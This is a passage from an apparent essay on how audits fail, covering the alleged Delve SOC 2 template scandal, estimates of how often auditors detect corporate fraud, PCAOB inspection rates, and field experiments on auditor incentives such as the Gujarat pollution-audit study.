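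Identical text is much harder to explain in the section on tests and results, where the auditor should describe what she did and found at one company. DeepDelver reports that the tests and results were identical across the Type II reports. The one exception to the 493, a report for Duos Edge, part of a listed company, had a detailed description that seemed to be the company's own, but its tests and conclusions were still the standard ones.

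Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had supplied a description of its business. Drafts from test rows in the spreadsheet, where somebody had typed "g" or "sdf" as the company's name, also contained a finished auditor's report. One draft had the cover of the audit firm Accorian but the licence number of another firm, Accorp.

### The odds of 259 clean reports

All 259 Type II reports state that the auditor could not test how well incident response worked, because the company had reported no security incidents. They even share a missing word ("because there no security incidents"). Most of the reports seem to cover about three months. Suppose each firm independently had a 2% chance of a reportable incident in that time. The chance that none of them had one would be

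0.98²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. On average, about five of the firms should have had an incident.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 2% chance per firm. If the chance is 1%, all 259 firms would be clean 7% of the time, and at 0.5%, 27% of the time. Many of Delve's customers are small and young, and they may have had few incidents or failed to notice them. The files also include test entries and repeated drafts, so there may be fewer than 259 firms. Incidents are also not fully independent. A flaw at a shared supplier can affect many firms at once, which makes both very bad quarters and completely clean ones more common than the formula implies.

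Two other results in the same reports are harder to attribute to chance. All 259 state that the client had no significant changes in key personnel and lost no customers during the period. Even if 95% of start-ups get through three months without a significant change in personnel, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 1 in 590,000. Every report also lists cyber insurance as a control and states that the auditor could not test it because there had been no cyber incidents. An auditor can check whether a company has insurance by asking for the policy.

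If the results were innocent placeholders, which the auditor would replace after doing the tests, the drafts would not be evidence of what happened at any firm, and all these calculations would be irrelevant. The case therefore depends on whether the final reports differed from the drafts. DeepDelver compared drafts with reports that customers later published and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. The post gives two examples, Ziina and Cluely, and asserts that the same is true of the rest.

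### Delve's replies

In its first reply, Delve said that it gives customers a draft report to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It attributed the similar wording to standard frameworks and to templates that the auditors supply. It said that the board minutes and policies were also templates, which customers had to review and correct.

A template for the auditor's section could reasonably list the tests, but it is hard to see why it would include their results. If the auditors supplied the results too, as Delve's answer might suggest, much of the blame would shift from Delve to them, but a customer's report would be no more reliable.

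The second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, came in early April. In it, Kaushik wrote that DeepDelver was not a whistleblower. He believed that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He also confirmed that the spreadsheet was Delve's own. If he is right about the theft, readers have reason to distrust DeepDelver's selection and commentary, but the theft would not change the text of the drafts.

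In the same statement, Kaushik apologised for falling short of the company's standards and announced that Delve was halting all automation that touched audit work. It would also offer free re-audits and remove audit firms that did not meet its standards. Two weeks earlier, Delve had described the firms in its network as established and widely used. These steps address the practices DeepDelver had described, but they are not an admission of fraud, and a company under this much pressure might take them even if it had not committed fraud.

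| Claim | Evidence | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A Delve spreadsheet linked to customers' draft reports | Kaushik confirmed it | First human error, later a targeted attack |
| Drafts contained audit results before any testing | The leaked files | Drafts are for editing, and auditors test afterwards |
| 321 of 322 customers' public security pages listed the same 51 controls | DeepDelver's count, from pages open to anyone | Customers adopt a standard set of controls |
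| Final reports matched the drafts | DeepDelver's comparison, illustrated for two companies | Only independent auditors issue final reports |
| Delve invented training and device records for employees | DeepDelver's word, with screenshots | Denied |
| Audit firms signed without looking at evidence | DeepDelver's inference from the identical text | The firms are independent and accredited |

The first three claims are well documented. Anyone with enough of the final reports could settle the fourth. The main source for the last two is DeepDelver, who later added a video and Slack messages, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, gives the same counts, but this does not corroborate the claims about Delve's conduct.

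### Who should have noticed

A company that buys software from a Delve customer relies on a chain of people. The supplier's managers sign an assertion that the controls worked, and an accounting firm tests it. Every three years or so, another accounting firm examines a selection of that firm's work in a peer review. The AICPA writes the standards and runs the main peer review programme, while state boards license accountants and can revoke their licences. The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies and broker-dealers, not SOC 2 reports.

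If DeepDelver's account is true, the first failure was at the supplier being audited, whose managers knew whether their board had met. The auditor should have caught the problem next, because seeing the same board minutes from one client after another is an obvious reason to ask questions. DeepDelver reports that Prescient Assurance, which DeepDelver treats as a serious firm, wrote its own tests and conclusions but still accepted the standard minutes for the AI company Lovable. False evidence could therefore have passed a genuine audit too.

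Peer reviewers ought to notice if a firm has no working papers behind a report, but they would be much less likely to notice that hundreds of reports are the same, because they look at only a few. Buyers have the same difficulty. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises them to be suspicious of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations, but a buyer with one report cannot see the other 258. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and almost nobody outside the audit firm and the software vendor can compare them. The leak made comparison possible, and a simple text search was then enough to find the matching text. If auditors had to file their reports with the AICPA or a state board, either could run such a search routinely.

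Some customers never opened the report, but others found problems by asking for the documents behind it. DeepDelver's company lost several deals after customers sent detailed security questions. It had no penetration test to show them, and its latest risk assessment was Delve's standard one.

For ISO 27001, the equivalent check is accreditation, though certifiers in many countries can operate without it. Delve says the firms in its network are accredited, while Inc. summarises the accusation as outsourcing to unaccredited firms overseas. A buyer can check by looking up a certificate's issuer in the accreditation body's register. DeepDelver also stresses that several of the firms operate from India behind American or British addresses. A misleading address is a fair complaint, but a firm's location is not evidence about the quality of its work.

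### Competition on price and speed

About a month before DeepDelver's post, the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, warned of similar problems in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The article describes dozens of software vendors, some of which promise SOC 2 "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Some refer their customers to a network of accounting firms, often small ones, and some advertise thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some reports that you could compare any five and find that only the client's logo differed.

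Such referrals give the auditor a reason to please the vendor as well as the client. A vendor can send hundreds of clients, each paying for a report, and an auditor who qualifies too many opinions or takes too long over them could lose all of that work. The Journal of Accountancy warns that accountants' independence may come into question if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the vendor promises clients a favourable outcome.

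DeepDelver reports being quoted less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate together, in private messages that the post does not reproduce. If half of that pays for the SOC 2 work and an auditor's time costs $40 an hour, the fee covers 25 hours. That is about half an hour for each of the 51 controls on Delve's standard list, with nothing left for planning, review or profit. A careful auditor could hardly do a Type II examination on that budget.

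Most of the accountants the magazine quotes work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, so they have a reason to complain. The vendors answer that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and the accountants agree that pulling evidence straight from a client's systems is better than collecting screenshots. Demand also keeps growing. McKenzie argues in *Delve into compliance theatre* that frameworks such as SOC 2 were designed to spread from firm to firm. A company with a report has to vet its own suppliers, and the easiest way is to ask them for a report too. Many of those suppliers just want to have a report and care little about what it contains.

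### Consequences so far

Delve's investors and customers reacted within weeks. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Y Combinator parted ways with the company. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* adds that Y Combinator was not the first investor to distance itself, and also names Insight Partners, which led Delve's $32 million funding round in 2025. A reporter for Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* contacted all 11 customers named in the post, and none of the handful that replied stood by Delve. The list of customers is disputed. Inc. names Lovable among those moving to a rival, but according to Infinity Compliance, Lovable said that it was not a Delve customer. It may have left earlier.

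The AICPA was already exploring a "SOC Quality Center", which would give participating firms a mark of quality. The mark might help buyers who look for it, but it would be voluntary and so would do nothing about firms that never apply. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, a commentary by Oliver, an accountant, argues that oversight has fallen behind and that the AICPA has to police the use of its logo. The state boards have the stronger power, since an accountant without a licence cannot sign a SOC 2 report.

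### LiteLLM

In 2026, malware infected the open-source project of LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to different AI models. TechCrunch reports that LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications, which establishes only the order of events. As with the breaches at PowerSchool and LastPass, the audit matters only if a proper one would have found the weakness in the control that failed, and nobody has shown that for LiteLLM.

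### A missing audit and missing security

Even if every accusation is true, Delve's customers were not necessarily insecure. One customer, Scape, states in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. This may well be true, since a firm with good security could have bought a worthless report because a customer demanded one. But buyers now have only Scape's word for it, as they would if it had no SOC 2 report.

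The remedies also differ from those for the earlier cases. PowerSchool's SOC 2 auditor could have used a wider scope, and EY could have written to Wirecard's bank. Neither a wider scope nor a larger sample helps if the auditor tests nothing. Somebody then has to check that the audit took place, and the best evidence is the auditor's own record of when she asked for each document, what she received, which items she chose to test and how many hours she spent. An honest firm could produce those records for any of the 259 reports within days. A state board investigating the firms would probably start by asking for them.

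## How often audits miss failures

The cases so far show how audits fail, but not how often. Enron and Wirecard became famous because they collapsed, and audits that go well don't prompt inquiries. To calculate a miss rate, researchers would need a list of every company with a serious problem, discovered or not, and a count of how many had received a clean report. No such list can exist, so researchers have had to estimate the rate indirectly.

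### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions and excluded smaller and foreign companies, dismissed suits, and settlements below $3 million, which usually indicate a weak claim. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the problem. The companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the 216 cases may have involved negligence or honest error rather than fraud.

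In 64 of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, and short sellers, journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13% to 15%. Auditors exposed about 10%, or 16 cases, and the SEC 7%. When the researchers weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7%. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron.

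The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after October 2002, when a new American standard gave auditors more responsibility for looking for fraud. The standard may have caused the rise. But Enron and WorldCom had recently collapsed, Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies, and Congress had just passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and any of these could have made auditors more careful.

The sample contains only frauds that became public, so the 10% is not the chance that an auditor catches a fraud. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody found, which would make auditors look worse, and frauds that an auditor or a director stopped early, which would make them look better. The 10% also excludes cases where an auditor was about to report the fraud but a journalist published first.

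### Andersen's former clients

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, tried to estimate how many frauds go undetected. About a fifth of large American listed companies had Andersen as their auditor in 2001, and all of them soon needed a new one. The new auditors had good reason to check the old accounts, while journalists and short sellers were looking for another fraud like Enron's. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them would be fraud that normal scrutiny misses.

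The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. In each group, the rate of exposed fraud is the true rate of fraud multiplied by the chance that somebody exposes it. The method makes two assumptions:

- Before Andersen's collapse, fraud was equally common in both groups.
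- Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.

Under the first assumption the true rate of fraud cancels out, and under the second the chance of exposure at the former Andersen clients is 100%. This leaves

chance of detection in normal times = exposed rate at other companies ÷ exposed rate at former Andersen clients

The researchers applied this formula to four measures of misconduct. The numbers of companies below follow from the totals and ratios that they report.

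| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that came to light through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrections of published accounts, except clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Class actions for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

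The researchers' best estimate combines the first two measures, because a new auditor was more likely to find the kind of misconduct they cover than, say, price-fixing. By this estimate, about a third of frauds come to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). Class actions reveal securities fraud at about 3.4% of large companies in an average year. Dividing 3.4% by a third gives the study's best-known result, that about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year (interval 7% to 14%).

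The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Before the collapse, known fraud was about as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups for 2004–2006. If the second assumption is wrong and some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower than a third.

The estimate is still less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The first row of the table compares 7 companies with 14. The second row has a much larger sample, but it counts corrected accounts, and some of the errors may have been honest. A new auditor also has a reason to reopen a disgraced predecessor's doubtful judgments, so some of the extra corrections may reflect stricter accounting rather than hidden fraud. Using the 47% detection rate from the class actions lowers the estimated share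 of companies committing fraud from 10% to about 7%.

The one-third figure covers detection by anyone, including journalists and employees. In the earlier study, auditors exposed 16 of the 216 known frauds, or about 7%. If those 216 were a third of the total, auditors publicly exposed between 2% and 3% of all frauds. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples, and it leaves out any frauds that auditors stopped quietly.

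### Theft by employees

Most fraud against organisations is theft by people who work there. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. External auditors detected only about 2% of them first. Tips exposed 43%, internal auditors found 15% and managers' reviews found 13%.

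The 2% is very low given that external auditors had examined the accounts of 83% of the victims. But only 6% of the cases involved false accounts, while 90% involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. An auditor who followed every rule could easily miss a $100,000 theft at a large company, because it is far below the materiality threshold. The frauds that external auditors did find were larger, with a median loss of more than $300,000.

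The 83% is also hard to interpret by itself, because the survey covers only victims and so doesn't show how many organisations without a fraud had their accounts audited. The sample is not random either, since ACFE relied on examiners to submit cases.

The survey is therefore better evidence of what customers should not expect from an audit than of how well auditors do their job. The two studies by Dyck and colleagues are more relevant to the false accounts that auditors do promise to look for.

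### What the PCAOB's inspectors find

Inspectors can judge an audit without waiting for the client to fail. Each year, PCAOB staff review the auditors' files for some audits of listed companies. The most serious findings, listed in Part I.A of the PCAOB's reports, are that the auditor signed the opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it.

The PCAOB's latest reports on the six largest American firms, published in August 2026, show a steep fall in these findings. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the following rates for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four) and the two next-largest firms.

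| Year of inspection | Big Four | BDO | Grant Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 86% | 54% |
| 2024 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB expected a deficiency rate of 39% for 2024, down from 46% the year before. At small firms outside the global networks, which it inspects every three years, the rate was 61%. Bloomberg's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it examined in 2025.

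These percentages measure how often audits were deficient, not how often they missed a failure. An auditor who never writes to the client's bank to confirm the cash has done a deficient audit even if all the cash is there, and one who follows every rule may still accept a good forgery. The PCAOB also chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the deficiency rate across all audits is probably lower. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) says that inspection findings are not a full assessment of a firm, which is fair, although the Center represents the firms. Still, the findings show that auditors often sign without the evidence their rules require, even when no scandal follows.

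The fall to 8% is so steep that some observers doubt it. At EY, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and in 3 of 64 in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have grown more lenient instead. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the 2024 improvement but none for the much larger one in 2025. The year before, it gave all four firms' reports the same date, but this time the dates were up to nine weeks apart, possibly because some firms persuaded the board to remove findings.

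The post describes this as speculation, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, but the rate has been low before. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021. The rates alone don't show how much of any change is due to the auditors and how much to the inspectors. A second team could separate the two by re-inspecting some of the same files without knowing the first result.

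### Going-concern warnings

An auditor also has to consider whether the client is likely to stay in business for about another year. If there is substantial doubt, the auditor adds a going-concern warning to the report, even if the accounts are accurate.

KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion on 24 February 2023. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, two days after it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The bank's accounts had disclosed large unrealised losses on its bonds, so KPMG's opinion on the figures may well have been right. But KPMG did not warn that customers might notice those losses and withdraw their money.

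Failing to warn that a company might collapse is a different kind of error from giving a clean opinion on false accounts. Auditors can also err the other way, by warning about a company that survives. They have some reason to avoid this, because a warning can frighten lenders and help cause the collapse.

Andersen's collapse gives some evidence that auditors issue more warnings when they are more suspicious of a client. Dyck and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Krishnan and colleagues, in which Big Four auditors gave going-concern warnings to 5.6% of the large clients they took over from Andersen and 2.3% of their other large clients. Either the auditors gave too few warnings to their existing clients or they gave too many to the new ones. To tell which, we would have to know how many companies in each group later failed.

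The result was reversed among small companies, where former Andersen clients received warnings 6.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for others. This is probably because the Big Four accepted nearly all of Andersen's large clients but only the healthiest of its small ones. Because of this selection effect, the two groups differed before they were audited, and comparing them gives little evidence about the auditors.

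### Certified and uncertified companies

Selection effects are an even bigger problem for security certificates, because companies decide for themselves whether to get one. The British government promotes Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic measures such as firewalls and prompt software updates, partly by saying that certified organisations make far fewer insurance claims, but that difference could exist even if the certificate did nothing.

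Suppose that 1% of companies with a security team make a claim each year, compared with 6% of companies without one, and that certification does not change either rate. If 80% of certified companies have a team, their rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If 20% of uncertified companies have one, their rate is 5%. Certified companies would then make 60% fewer claims, even though certification had not prevented any.

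Selection effects can also make certificates look worse than they are. Companies often seek a SOC 2 report because they hold data for large customers, and the same data attracts attackers. A company with good monitoring is also more likely to notice a breach and report it, so a simple count of breaches could favour the companies with the weakest security.

A better study would compare companies of the same size and industry with similar defences, and follow them from before certification until some years after. The strongest design would offer free certification to randomly chosen applicants, then compare their insurance claims with those of the other applicants.

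Evidence that Cyber Essentials works would not show that SOC 2 or ISO 27001 works, because Cyber Essentials requires specific technical measures, whereas the other two let the company set much of its own standard. We also can't apply the detection rates for corporate fraud to SOC 2 or ISO 27001, since finding a false sale in the accounts is a different task from finding an unprotected login page.

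### What a clean report is worth

Detection rates determine how much a clean report should change a reader's mind, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the change. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 firms are bad, that auditors catch a third of the bad ones, and that they never accuse a sound firm. The first two figures resemble the estimates for corporate fraud in the study of Andersen's former clients, but that study measured detection by anyone, so one third is a generous estimate for auditors.

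The auditors catch 33 bad firms and give clean reports to the other 67, along with all 900 sound firms. The chance that a firm with a clean report is bad is then

67 ÷ (67 + 900) ≈ 6.9%

The clean report lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that the firm is bad by only about three percentage points, from 10% to about 7%. The size of the drop depends mostly on what share of bad firms the auditors catch.

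| Share of bad firms caught | Bad firms among those with clean reports | Chance that a firm with a clean report is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97 of 997 | 9.7% |
| 33% | 67 of 967 | 6.9% |
| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |

The first row is close to the rough estimate of how many frauds auditors expose publicly. At that rate, a clean report is almost no evidence that fraud is absent.

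She learns much more from an unfavourable report. If auditors never accuse a sound firm, every accused firm is bad. Even if they wrongly accuse 5% of sound firms, 42% of the accused firms (33 of 78) are bad, more than four times the original 10%.

A company that relies on many suppliers needs more than a small reduction in the risk from each. If it has ten suppliers with clean reports, each with a 6.9% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 51%, compared with 65% without the reports.

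Repeated audits help if they are independent. If five independent audits each had a one-in-three chance of catching a bad firm, only about 13 of the 100 bad firms would still have a clean record, and the chance that a firm with a clean record is bad would fall to 1.4%. But the same auditor usually returns with the same methods, so a fraud that passed the first audit will probably pass the next, as happened at Wirecard. A long series of clean reports from one auditor is therefore much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

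### Misconduct that audits prevent

Defenders of auditing can object that all these figures count the failures auditors miss but not the ones they prevent. Some managers never falsify the accounts because they expect an auditor to check. Others make mistakes, or try something doubtful, and correct it when the auditor objects. Enron declined the corrections Andersen proposed for 1997, but when a client accepts its auditor's corrections, the published accounts are right and outsiders never learn there was a problem.

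This is a strong objection, because the Bayes calculation's starting point, that 10% of firms are bad, comes from a world in which large companies already have auditors. Suppose that 20% would be bad without audits, and that the prospect of an audit deters half of them. Audits would then have cut the risk from 20% to 10% before anyone read a report, and a clean report would cut it further to 6.9%. Most of the benefit would come from deterrence rather than from the auditor's opinion.

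We do not know the size of this effect. In the ACFE survey, victims with audited accounts had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for victims without, and their frauds lasted 12 months instead of 15. The audits may explain these differences, but all 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with smaller losses, and organisations that have one such measure tend to have others. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 91% had audited accounts, compared with 51% of smaller ones. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the survey cannot show how many frauds never started.

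Even weak deterrence could pay for itself. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud at large American listed companies cost $254 billion in 2004, and cite an estimate that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act costs $19.9 billion a year. They calculate that the Act would be worth its cost if it lowered the share of companies starting a fraud from 10% to 9%. The $254 billion estimate depends on the 10% figure, which is uncertain, but if the true cost were half as much, a reduction of about two percentage points would be enough.

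Audits deter misconduct only if people believe the auditor will check. A finance chief who expects the auditor to write to the bank has good reason not to invent a balance. The managers at DeepDelver's company who adopted ready-made board minutes evidently did not expect anyone to ask who had attended.

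## Experiments on who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to look closely for problems, because the client can hire someone else next year. The Enron case doesn't show how much this motive affects an auditor's judgement. To find out, researchers have to change who hires and pays the auditor for some auditees, keep the usual arrangement for others, and learn independently what the auditors should have reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

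### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. Under the original system, most of these plants hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

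The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
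- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to the plants unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how well the readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

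The researchers scored accuracy separately for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

For sulphur dioxide, the legal limit was 40 parts per million and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings varied, was 108. If an auditor reported 38 and the back-check found 92, the score would be −0.5. One such gap is weak evidence of misreporting, because a plant's emissions change from day to day. But an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low, so the researchers averaged the scores over nine pollutants.

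Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. These checks measured how often auditors misreported when the plant chose and paid them.

### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gases, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit.

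| Measure | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

The second row is derived from the study's regression estimates, which imply that auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

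The clustering of auditors' readings just below the limit points to false reporting because the back-checks did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had cleaned their emissions just enough to comply. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported. Auditors had no reason to make a client look worse, but writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring, so some of the false readings probably came from skipped work.

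Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that those taken under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting differently under the new rules, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

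### The effect on emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. The estimate also depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11, though the researchers had good evidence that the extreme readings were real.

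*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated, puts the reduction in "air and water pollutants" at 28%. A percentage is easier to understand than standard deviations, but this one doesn't show that the result for air was weak.

The share of pollution readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many of them still exceeded it. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

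### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested all four changes together because there were too few plants to test each one separately. Its results therefore don't show what would have happened if the regulator had changed only who paid the auditor.

Incentive pay began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when incentive pay started, with no similar jump at the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but incentive pay is the most likely explanation.

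The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges back-checked one of their clients under that system, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. The higher fee probably did little by itself, because firms working under both systems had the extra money whichever plant they were visiting, and without back-checks an auditor could simply have kept it.

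The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe one, and an auditor who faces back-checks but depends on the plant for next year's work still gains from a reputation for leniency.

A reform in Italy gives better evidence on random assignment. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets, but from 2012 the government assigned auditors by lottery as existing terms ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with those that switched later. Towns with randomly assigned auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be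 reappointed, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

The Italian reform did not include Gujarat's back-checks or accuracy bonus, so random assignment seems to help without them. But the study measured towns' finances rather than the accuracy of audit reports. Italian auditors also advise the towns they audit, so a new auditor could have improved the finances by giving better advice.

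Regulators in India have adopted parts of the package. According to J-PAL, Gujarat introduced software in 2015 that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave it to later guidelines to set the fee and how auditors receive it.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

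Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false. But an auditor judging a difficult accounting question may favour the client without realising it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested for this with 139 auditors from a Big Four firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

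Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong (p = 0.037). But the auditors had only read a sentence about who their client was, and nobody had paid them or threatened to replace them. They were also unusually wary, since all had recently moved from Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". The title may have made them more careful, or they may have guessed from it what the researchers expected to find.

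In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents who advised them. The agents then valued the company in private, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. If they were trying to win the bonus, they believed their biased valuations.

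Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gain, and some hoped for further work from the client. The pay scheme did not significantly affect their private valuations. Moore and colleagues conclude that taking a client's side mattered more than money. They may be right, but with only 56 agents spread over three pay schemes and two roles, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents also started out as advocates, whereas auditors are supposed to be impartial from the beginning.

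Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of gradual, unnoticed compromise "moral seduction". If it is common, paying auditors from a central pool will not be enough where they still work closely with the client and see themselves as on its side.

### Audits of supplier factories

Brands often require the factories that supply them to follow a code of conduct, and send auditors to check. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what makes these auditors stricter. Their data covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, according to a summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

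This is what we would expect if payment affects auditors, and the sample is far larger than in the experiments. But nobody assigned the payer at random, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. Nobody back-checked the audits either, so a short list of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory.

The study also found that payment was only one of several influences. Teams reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, when all their members were men, and when they had visited the supplier before. The last result could mean that auditors grow friendlier with a supplier over time, or that the supplier had fixed the problems found on the first visit. The results for experience and training suggest that some auditors miss violations because they don't know what to look for, and changing who pays would not fix that.

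### Fees, reputation and lawsuits

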